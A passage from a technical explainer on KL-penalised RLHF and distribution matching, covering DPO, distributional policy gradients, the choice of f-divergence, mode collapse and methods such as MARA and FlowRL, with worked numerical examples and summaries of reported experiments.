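The mathematics is older than large language models. Control theory studies how to steer systems such as robots, and a controller usually has to balance the benefit of reaching a goal against a penalty for intervening. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, from the mid-2000s, measured this penalty by the KL divergence between the system's behaviour with and without the controller, which makes the optimisation problem convex and gives a formula for the best controls. Todorov's later lecture slides (2014) describe a controller that may impose any behaviour but is penalised for pushing the system away from its "passive dynamics", meaning what the system would do if left alone. In RLHF, the base model corresponds to the passive dynamics.

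In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) rewrote Todorov's problems as minimising a single KL divergence. This made finding the best controls a probabilistic inference problem, so they could apply approximate inference methods to cases too complex for exact computation, including a block-stacking task and a cooperative game.

The optimality variable comes from a tutorial by Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which groups several versions of this idea under the name "control as inference". The tutorial attaches an optimality variable to each step of a sequence of actions and infers which actions are likely, given that every step is optimal. Its basic version gives all actions equal prior probability, so the objective becomes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the actions are.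 Replacing this uniform prior with a base model turns the entropy term into a KL penalty. Levine notes that a non-uniform prior can instead be included in the reward, so the replacement doesn't need a new theory. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces the framework back to Todorov and criticises it for settings where the controller must learn how an unknown system behaves.

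Levine's derivation is simplest when each action has only one possible outcome. Writing text meets this condition, because adding a given token to a response always produces the same longer response. Agents that use websites or other tools can face uncertain outcomes, which need separate treatment.

Researchers applied KL control to generative models of music, molecules and dialogue before Ziegler and colleagues used it with human preferences in 2019. According to a footnote by Korbak and colleagues, the 2019 paper mentions the optimal policy briefly, without a reference or a derivation. The formula for that policy therefore predates the two papers by Korbak's teams in 2022. Their distribution-matching paper gave a short proof through the reverse KL and compared the approach with methods that start from an explicit target. The Bayesian-inference paper argued that the target is the better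 way to understand RLHF, and questioned whether reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for fine-tuning.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula for p* gives the optimal model for a known reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran it in reverse to find the reward for which a given model is optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

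r(y) = β·log(p*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z

This alone is of little use, because nobody can compute Z for real responses. But the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·log(p*(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − β·log(p*(y₂)/π0(y₂))

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces p* in this expression with the model being trained and uses the result in the ordinary reward-model loss. For each comparison the loss is

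−log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π0(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π0(rejected)))

The quantity β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) is called the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response y more probable and negative if less probable. DPO thus trains the language model as if it were a reward model. It needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names the resulting simplicity and stability as DPO's main advantages.

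In the example, the fine-tuned model starts identical to the base model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference in every pair is 50%. At the tilted distribution with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and C, and 1.45 for D. These are the original scores minus 0.55, so they give the same predicted preferences as the original scores. DPO selects the version of the reward for which Z = 1.

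Gradient descent on the loss changes the parameters in the direction

β·σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen))·[∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor in front makes the update larger when the model has the order wrong. It is 0.27 if the chosen response already leads by 1 and 0.73 if it trails by 1. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

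In theory, DPO and RLHF with the same β lead to the same target if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover all the relevant responses, and both methods reach their optimum. Coverage matters because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that labelers compared. Suppose they compare A, B and C but never see D. The loss fixes the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C, but it is the same whatever the probability of D. A model that answers D 90% of the time can fit the comparisons as well as one that never does. In RLHF, the reward model would assign D some score, perhaps a bad one, and that score would determine D's share of the target. In DPO, the probability of D depends on how the network generalises from its training examples. A later section covers over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods.

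The inversion also shows that any target distribution p* can be the optimum of a penalised reward, provided p* avoids responses the base model rules out. Setting the reward to β·log(p*(y)/π0(y)), or to minus infinity for responses that p* excludes, makes p* the optimum. The reward that produced balanced biographies is one example. Korbak and colleagues object that the target in RLHF is not a free choice, because it follows from the reward and β, but the reward can itself be chosen to produce a given target. Korbak's thesis calls distribution matching "strictly more general", but the extra generality lies mostly in the freedom to use a divergence other than the reverse KL.

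### What the identity leaves open

The identity describes the optimum of the penalised objective, which training may not reach. The objective has a single peak as a function of the response probabilities, but training adjusts network parameters, using noisy gradients from a limited number of samples.

An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that PPO sometimes falls short of the target distribution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the base model for 22 training runs. PPO models obtained less reward than DPO models at every divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. No distribution can have a higher expected reward than a tilted distribution with the same divergence from the base model, so the PPO models must have fallen short of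 the tilted distributions. This doesn't show that DPO reached them. DPO's own target was also slightly different, because the classifier always preferred the more positive review, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes some randomness. Better PPO implementations might also narrow the gap.

In a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 acted as judge and preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Two methods with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce noticeably different models.

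The network may also be unable to represent the target. The tilted distribution concerns whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To follow p*, it must choose each token with probability

p*(next token | text so far) = π0(next token | text so far) · W(text so far + next token)/W(text so far)

where W is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways in which the base model might complete the text. Suppose A and D begin with one word, and B and C with another. The base model starts with the first word 61% of the time. W is 1.10 after that word and 1.73 before it, so at β = 1 the target starts with it only 0.61 × 1.10/1.73 = 39% of the time. The network has to make this adjustment at the very first token, when the reward is still several tokens away. For a long mathematical proof, it would have to know which opening steps tend to lead to a correct answer. Khalifa and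 colleagues' supervised test with the word "amazing" showed that even a simple requirement can be difficult.

The choice of β is also open, because the identity holds for every β and each one gives a different target. Korbak and colleagues describe β as a parameter "without a clear meaning". Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both β and all the scores leaves the target unchanged. With Bradley–Terry scores, β = 1 does have a simple interpretation. The target multiplies the base model's odds of giving one response rather than another by the odds that a labeler prefers it. But nothing in the theory makes this the best value, and smaller values increase the influence of errors in the reward. D makes up 4% of the target at β = 1, 14% at β = 0.5 and 58% at β = 0.25.

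Finally, the theory does not describe the path that training takes. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that, throughout RLHF training, expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL from the base model. They acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not explain this. The tilt formula offers a partial explanation. If the rewards of the base model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then tilting by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a divergence of s²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

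gain in expected reward = s·√(2·KL(π‖π0))

For other reward distributions, the formula is approximately right when the tilt is weak. In the example, it predicts a gain of 0.28 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.29. But the formula describes the optimal model for each value of β. A model in training usually has a fixed β and has not reached its optimum, so it would follow the same curve only if each intermediate model were close to a tilted distribution with a larger β.

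## The choice of divergence, and where the equivalence ends

Maximising a KL-penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. A trainer can also minimise another divergence to the same target, such as the forward KL, KL(p*‖π). If the model reaches the target exactly, the choice makes no difference, because all the divergences in this section are zero there and positive everywhere else. Otherwise, minimising the forward KL may produce a model with a lower penalised reward than minimising the reverse KL would, so matching the target is no longer equivalent to maximising that reward.

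### Distributional Policy Gradients

Reducing the forward KL normally requires samples from the target, as in supervised fine-tuning. When the target is a tilted or filtered distribution, the trainer usually has a formula for it but no samples. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) introduced Distributional Policy Gradients (DPG), which reweights the model's own samples instead. Khalifa and colleagues' method uses this algorithm.

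Write the target as p*(y) = P(y)/Z, where P(y) is a weight that the trainer can compute for any response, such as π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The gradient of the forward KL is

∇KL(p*‖π) = −E_p*[∇log π(y)] = −Σ p*(y)·∇log π(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) gives an average over the model's own responses:

∇KL(p*‖π) = −(1/Z)·E_π[(P(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y)]

The ratio P(y)/π(y), called an importance weight, is large for responses the model produces too rarely. The trainer samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its weight. In the example with responses A to D and β = 1, the weight at the start of training is exp(r), which is 1 for A, 2.72 for B and C, and 7.39 for D.

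All these weights are positive, so each time A appears in a batch the update makes it more probable. A becomes rarer only because the other responses get larger pushes. Korbak and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The natural choice is the average weight, which is simply Z:

E_π[P(y)/π(y)] = Σ P(y) = Z

Subtracting Z = 1.73 changes the weights to −0.73 for A, 0.98 for B and C, and 5.66 for D. In ordinary reinforcement learning the average reward changes with every update, but Z stays the same throughout training, so the trainer can estimate it from all the samples drawn so far.

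The benefit is clearest when the policy π matches the target, because P(y)/π(y) then equals Z for every response. The baseline makes every update exactly zero in this case. Without it, each sampled response would still produce an update weighted by Z, and these updates would cancel only on average over many samples.

Khalifa and colleagues draw samples from a proposal distribution q, a frozen earlier copy of the model, and weight each sample y by P(y)/q(y). They replace q with the current model only when the current model has a lower forward KL from the target than q does. If q were the target itself, the method would be supervised fine-tuning with unlimited fresh examples.

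DPG shows that the forward KL can be minimised without sampling from the target, as long as P(y) can be computed, although a few very large importance weights can make the gradient noisy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, rules out the forward KL on the grounds that nobody can sample from the target.

### A policy gradient with no expected reward

The DPG update has the form of a policy gradient with the reward R(y) = P(y)/π(y), but DPG does not maximise the expected value of R, because that value is Z for every model.

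Korbak and colleagues use the term "parametric reward" for a reward that, like this one, depends on the model's own parameters. Such rewards add a term, E_π[∇R(y)], to the gradient. This term is zero for the KL-penalised reward but not for DPG's reward, P/π. Since ∇(P/π) = −(P/π)·∇log π, the extra term in DPG exactly cancels the usual policy gradient, and the full gradient is zero. DPG omits the extra term and uses only the policy gradient, which points in the direction that reduces the forward KL.

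The resemblance is still useful because each DPG step, like a policy gradient step, has to estimate an average from noisy samples. Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2 small. Six tasks required every text to have some feature, such as the word "WikiLeaks" or positive sentiment. Two set the proportions of texts that should have certain features, and two combined both kinds of requirement.

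The baseline made training more stable and brought the models closer to their targets, but the models met the requirements only slightly more often. The baseline had a larger effect when batches were small. With the baseline, the model needed about a million samples before half its texts contained "amazing" when trained on batches of 256 texts, and about four million when trained on batches of 2,048. Without the baseline, the model trained on batches of 256 never got the word into half its texts.

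### When the divergence matters

Go and colleagues call a family of models well-specified if it contains the target. Every divergence then has the same minimum, but if the family does not contain the target, the best model can depend on the divergence.

Suppose the target gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and only two models are available:

| | First | Second | Third | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
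|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Wide model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The narrow model has a lower reverse KL than the wide model but a higher forward KL. The narrow model almost never gives the third response, which makes up about half of the target. This adds 0.49·log(0.49/0.01) = 1.91 to its forward KL but has little effect on its reverse KL, where that response has a weight of only 0.01. The wide model gives the second response about 17 times as often as the target does, which adds 0.94 to its reverse KL but has little effect on its forward KL, where that response has a weight of 0.02.

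Researchers therefore describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution) and the forward KL as mass-covering. These are tendencies, and which model fits better depends on the exact probabilities. If the target probabilities of the three responses were 0.485, 0.03 and 0.485, the reverse KL would be 0.63 for the narrow model and 0.55 for the wide one, so the wide model would fit better under both divergences.

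With the original target and β = 1, the penalised reward equals log Z minus the reverse KL, so the narrow model scores about 0.06 higher. Maximising the penalised reward therefore favours the narrow model, while DPG favours the wide one, even though both methods have the same target.

The choice of divergence can also matter even when the family contains the target, because training may stop before reaching it. Different divergences give different updates, so they produce different intermediate models.

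### The general gradient

Go and colleagues derived a single gradient formula for a large class of divergences. An f-divergence is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖p*) = Σ p*(y)·f(π(y)/p*(y))

(There is an extra term if the model can produce responses that the target rules out.) The derivative of each term is f′(π(y)/p*(y))·∇π(y), and ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), so

∇D_f(π‖p*) = E_π[f′(π(y)/p*(y))·∇log π(y)]

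Training thus works like a policy gradient with −f′(π(y)/p*(y)) as the reward, which Go and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. The table gives this pseudo-reward as a function of w = p*(y)/π(y), with constants chosen so that it is zero when the model matches the target. The last two columns show its value for a response that the model gives 100 times too rarely (w = 100) or 100 times too often (w = 0.01).

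| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | Too rare | Too common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w − 1 | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | log w | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of 1 − t | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t·log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as defined here, is the sum of the KL divergences of the model and the target from their average, though many authors halve this sum.

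The forward KL gives very large rewards to responses to which the model assigns too little probability, so a single rare sample can dominate a batch. The reverse KL gives large negative rewards to responses that are improbable under the target, and these rewards fall without limit as w approaches zero. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward never falls below −0.69 and grows only logarithmically as w increases.

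Both of the methods discussed so far are special cases. The forward KL gives DPG. For the reverse KL to a tilted distribution, the pseudo-reward is

log w = r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π0(y)) − log Z

which is the net score of RLHF divided by β, minus a constant.

The formula also implies that the reverse KL is the only smooth f-divergence for which matching the target is always the same as maximising the expected pseudo-reward. With t = π(y)/p*(y), the term missing from the gradient of the expected pseudo-reward is −Σ t·f″(t)·∇π(y). This term is zero if t·f″(t) is constant, because the probabilities always add up to one. Among twice-differentiable functions, t·f″(t) is constant only for multiples of t·log t, up to linear terms that don't affect the divergence, and these multiples give the reverse KL.

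### Experiments on small models

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small. The tasks included writing positive text, including a given word, changing the proportions of men and women, summarising news articles without introducing new names, and writing code that compiles.

For positive text, the target was a tilted distribution with β = 0.1. Training on the reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores but low variety, and it did not reduce any of the other three divergences. Training on any of those three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

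When the task was to include a given word, the forward KL did worst, even when measured by the forward KL itself. The researchers suspect its noisy pseudo-rewards were responsible. The reverse KL was unusable with a strict filter as the target, because it is infinite for any model that might omit the word. Total variation had trouble when the base model was already close to the target, because its pseudo-reward jumps between −½ and ½ however small the remaining difference.

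Across the tasks, the reverse KL tended to satisfy the preference well but with little variety, while the forward KL tended to give more variety but satisfy the preference less well. Jensen–Shannon was always among the best compromises, so Go and colleagues recommend it as a reasonable default. On the sentiment task, the ranking stayed broadly the same when they trained larger models, up to GPT-2 XL, although even that model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was small for 2023.

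Go and colleagues also tested whether the choice of divergence matters when the model is able to match the target. They used a pre-trained model as the target and trained another model with the same architecture to match it. The model trained with the forward KL still lagged behind, and its pseudo-rewards were noisy. The model trained with the reverse KL lost variety at first but later recovered it. At least some of the differences between divergences therefore come from the course of training, and a reverse-KL model may look collapsed partly because training stopped too soon.

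### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, applied the method to a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The target was a filter that keeps the base model's correct proofs in their original proportions. They used α-divergences, a family of f-divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. The pseudo-reward is

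(w^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

The training set had about 10,000 theorems and the test set had 200. The main measures were pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. With α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested, and its pass@1 was well above the base model's. With α of at least 0.995, pass@1 matched reinforcement learning's, and pass@256 was usually somewhat better. Small values of α required a cap on the pseudo-rewards to keep training stable.

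One comparison method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO whose baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Without a KL penalty, GRPO beat the base model on single attempts, but the base model caught up when both had around 16 attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the reverse KL, rather than the target, causes the loss of diversity. Other researchers dispute this, as the next section explains.

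The reported results only partly support this conclusion. GRPO without a penalty has no target distribution, so it has no reverse KL to minimise. The α-divergence also behaves much like plain reward maximisation when α is close to 1. At α = 0.999, a correct proof with w = 100 gets w^(1−α) − 1 = 0.005, and one with w = 1 gets 0, while every incorrect proof gets −1. Training therefore teaches the model to avoid errors but does almost nothing to balance probability among the correct proofs.

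They also ran GRPO with a penalty of β = 0.1, which does correspond to a reverse KL. With a 0/1 reward, the tilt multiplies the weight of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model proves a theorem 1% of the time, 99.6% of samples from the target are correct, so this target is almost the same as the filter. The run improved pass@1 and did not change pass@256 much. The model with α = 0.25 did better still, so the divergence may well matter. But much of the loss of coverage seems to come from leaving out the penalty.

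Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, changed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, rather than the distance to a target. They used the Bird dataset to train Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL database queries, then tested it on Bird, on Spider (another SQL dataset), and on mathematics. The SQL columns below give pass@16, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64.

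| Penalty | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the direction of the KL made almost no difference. On the other tests, the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon preserved much more of the base model's ability. However, these two methods applied the penalty only to questions the base model usually answered correctly, and calculated it from stored correct answers. They therefore kept retraining the model on its own earlier correct answers, which may explain some of the advantage.

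Researchers have also compared divergences in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher is often the same model with extra information in its prompt. Its probabilities are available for every possible token, so training can use the forward KL without noisy importance weights. Many of these methods compute the forward KL at each token of text the student has written, as *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching* (2026) does, whereas the forward KL over whole responses averages over text from the target.

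The forward KL has a clear advantage when the student has to learn something new. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with all the remaining probability on one other token. The forward KL pushes up the student's raw score for the right token about 100 times as hard as the reverse KL does, because the reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters reached 38% accuracy on questions about recent news with the forward KL and 11% with the reverse KL. On tool use, where the model already had some ability, the gap was smaller, at 66% against 56%. The other training settings came from the paper's main experiments, which used the forward KL, and this may have favoured it.

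Other results conflict. In *CRISP* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to reason in fewer words, the model trained with the forward KL collapsed into producing endless text and scored 5.7% on a set of mathematics problems, while the one trained with the reverse KL scored 95.7%. For safety training, *EOPSA* (2026) found the forward KL best, but *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found the reverse KL best. In *Fewer Tokens, More Self-Teaching*, which studies models that process images, the two divergences scored nearly the same overall, 82.3% and 82.8%.

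The Jensen–Shannon divergence has not been a reliable default either. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) argues for it when the teacher has seen a hint, because the student should learn from the teacher's corrections without copying everything the teacher wrote because of the hint. But in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with Jensen–Shannon scored 18%, compared with 66% for the forward KL and about 60% for the reverse KL.

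Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) tested the matching of proportions more directly in *MaD-RL*. They sorted responses into five categories, counted how often each appeared among several responses to the same prompt, and rewarded the categories that were too rare. They compared the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the two KL divergences and a squared-error measure on Qwen3-4B.

In the simplest tasks, every category was a correct answer. For example, the model had to name one of the five oceans, and the target might be to name each equally often. The forward KL came closest to the target by all four measures. In the other experiments, the model solved mathematics problems in a mixture of five human languages, or programming problems in a mixture of five programming languages, with an additional reward for correct solutions. The reverse KL came closest in five of these six cases. Kulkarni and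 colleagues could not tell which difference between the experiments caused the reversal. Controlling the mixture also lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with a reward for correctness alone.

In some runs, a category that the target included fell below 2% of responses. If all the sampled responses to a prompt belong to the same category, they all get the same reward for matching the target. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which leaves zero for each response, so this reward can't bring the missing categories back. Changing the divergence doesn't solve this problem, because training on the model's own samples can't directly reward responses that never appear in those samples.

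## Why a perfectly matched target can still lack diversity

A fine-tuned model may lack variety because training missed the target, or because the target itself has little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that common settings of KL-penalised training produce targets with little variety, so a model can collapse even when training optimises its objective correctly.

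### The ratio between two responses

Dividing one tilted probability by another cancels the normalising constant:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the base model gives two responses the same probability, only the difference in reward matters, and its effect is exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues take a difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. The better response becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable as the other. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so with such a small β the target can put almost all its probability on one of them. (Two long responses can also differ enormously in base probability, so the first factor still counts.)

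Responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model at every β, as B and C do in the example with responses A to D. Lowering β therefore never makes C more likely relative to B. Automatic checks usually give every correct answer a reward of 1, so this applies to most training on mathematics and code. If the base model produces one kind of correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the first kind is also a thousand times as likely under the target.

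When both factors differ, they cancel at a single value of β:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁))/log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂))

For B and D, the switch happens at β = 1/ln 26 ≈ 0.31. The target favours B above this value and the overrated D below it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a toy problem with 100 options, two of which had high rewards of 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the preferred option changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

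Whether any of this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability, a standard that the base model itself may fail. Korbak and colleagues were concerned with fine-tuning destroying the base model's variety. By their standard, equal rewards do no harm at the optimum, because the correct answers keep their original proportions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a still weaker standard. It offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every response that has some under the base model. That is true of the optimum, but at β = 0.1, C's share of the target is 0.06%, and a user would probably never see it.

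### Forward KL as a penalty

Replacing the usual penalty KL(π‖π0) with KL(π0‖π) looks like an easy way to keep more variety, since the new penalty grows without limit if the model abandons anything the base model writes. To find the optimum, note that the derivative of E_π[r] − β·KL(π0‖π) with respect to π(y) is r(y) + β·π0(y)/π(y). At the optimum this must equal the same constant, λ, for every response, or moving probability between two responses would raise the objective. Rearranging gives

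π(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ exceeds the highest reward and has whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response keeps some probability, but responses with equal rewards again keep the base model's ratio. As β approaches zero, λ approaches the highest reward, and the highest-scoring responses take nearly everything.

In the example with β = 1, λ is about 2.03. The forward KL penalty's optimum gives A 30%, B 25%, C 13% and D 33%, whereas the tilted distribution with β = 1 gives D only 4%. Since β has a different meaning under each penalty, comparing optima with the same expected reward is fairer. The reverse KL penalty reaches the forward KL optimum's expected reward of 1.03 at β = 0.46, where D is at 16% and the true utility is 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the forward KL optimum. KL(π0‖π) averages over the base model's responses, and only 1% of those are D, so making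 D far more common adds very little to the penalty.

Using a forward KL penalty also differs from minimising the forward KL to a target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed target makes the two equivalent, because the target would have to contain the term r(y)·π(y), which changes whenever the model does. The forward KL's reputation for mass covering therefore doesn't apply to the penalty. The distinction has some practical importance because a 2025 analysis by Tang and Munos, cited by GX-Chen and colleagues, suggests that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

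### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

If the target is the problem, one can change the reward until the target has the desired shape. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, does this in three steps:

1. Choose a threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in a batch, take the one with the highest base probability as the anchor, z.
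3. Give every good response y the reward r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

The added term offsets the base model's preference for z, so all the good responses become equally likely in the target. In the example, B is the anchor. At β = 0.5, C's reward rises by 0.5·ln 2 = 0.35, which doubles C's weight and makes it equal to B's. This increase shrinks in proportion to β, and at β = 0.001 it is only 0.0007.

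The table shows the targets at β = 0.5, first with D's score corrected to 0 and then with the mistaken score of 2. The threshold is 1.

| | Tilt, D corrected | MARA, D corrected | Tilt, D overrated | MARA, D overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 13% | 15% | 9% |
| B | 55% | 43% | 48% | 30% |
| C | 28% | 43% | 24% | 30% |
| D | 0.3% | 0.2% | 14% | 30% |
| Expected true utility | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

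With accurate scores, MARA evens out the probabilities of B and C and slightly raises true utility. With the mistaken score, D also passes the threshold and gets a large bonus because it is rare. MARA removes the base model's influence over responses that pass the threshold, so the base model no longer protects against rare responses that only look good.

MARA also equalises the probabilities of whole strings rather than of distinct solutions, and a correct solution can have a vast number of clumsy or oddly worded variants. Suppose the base model writes one neat proof 1% of the time, and writes each of 1,000 variants of another proof with a probability of one in a million. The neat proof starts out ten times as common as all those variants combined, but in the full MARA target it is 1,000 times rarer than they are. In practice MARA only adjusts responses that are sampled during training,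 which probably limits the effect.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task that avoids this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. With MARA, many runs learned the format and gave both answers about equally often.

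They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests, using a reward model to score the responses. RLOO, in the table below, is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each response. "Held-out reward" comes from a second reward model on a separate set of prompts, and "distinct answers" counts responses that differ in substance.

| | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
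|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in variety are modest. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version is not clearly better than RLOO. Neither version restores the base model's semantic diversity. The higher held-out reward is more encouraging because it suggests that MARA increased variety without making the answers worse.

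The last experiments were in drug design, where a model proposes molecules and each evaluation is expensive. MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method, with the same number of evaluations. On one task, MARA averaged 6,834 such molecules to REINVENT's 6,569, and 1,796 to 1,614 at a stricter threshold, though results varied widely between runs. Broader measures of chemical diversity hardly differed between the two methods.

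### Four methods for reasoning models

Several recent methods are meant to produce more varied reasoning by matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward. Their targets differ, and some of the methods are closer to ordinary penalised training than their descriptions suggest.

| Method | Target | Loss | Baselines | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | π0·exp(r/β)/Z | squared error in log probability, with a learned Z | REINFORCE++, PPO, GRPO | mathematics: 10.0% above GRPO, 5.1% above PPO |
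| GFlowRL | π0·exp(r/β)/Z | the same error, with Z estimated from each group of samples | the above and FlowRL | Codeforces rating of 2048, 144 above FlowRL |
| DMPO | exp(r/α), normalised within a group of samples | GRPO loss plus squared error in probability | GRPO, FlowRL and others | solution quality: 43.1%, against 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL |
| Inverse probability scaling | r, normalised over final outcomes | GRPO loss with each reward divided by the outcome's frequency | GRPO, FlowRL | error on a grid task: 0.003, against 0.028 for both baselines |

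**FlowRL.** Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, borrow from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. Their starting point is the loss

(log Z + log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/β)²

It is zero for every response when the model equals the tilted distribution. A small network learns log Z for each prompt. Averaged over the model's own samples, the gradient of this loss is

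2·E_π[(log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β)·∇log π(y)] = 2·∇KL(π‖p*)

The log Z term vanishes because E_π[∇log π] = 0, so this basic form of FlowRL has the same target as RLHF and minimises the same divergence.

Zhu and colleagues trained a modified version that divides the log probabilities by the number of tokens, because long responses otherwise made the gradients explode. It also sets 1/β to 15 and standardises the rewards within each group. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, the loss is then zero only for a tilted distribution with β = 1/15,000. Training surely stops far short of such an extreme target, so the target is a poor guide to how varied the final model's responses are.

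Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter model on code. The table gives the gains they report, averaged over six mathematics tests. They also report better results on code and more diverse solutions than the baselines. Because FlowRL changes the loss, the treatment of length and the effective β together, the comparison can't show that matching a distribution caused these gains.

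*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that FlowRL's learned Z was useless. Replacing it with random numbers changed average accuracy from 35.6% to 36.2%. The gradient above explains why, at least for responses of similar length, because a term that is the same for every response cancels on average and can only add noise. The noise was large enough that the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps in a training log the FlowRL team had made public.

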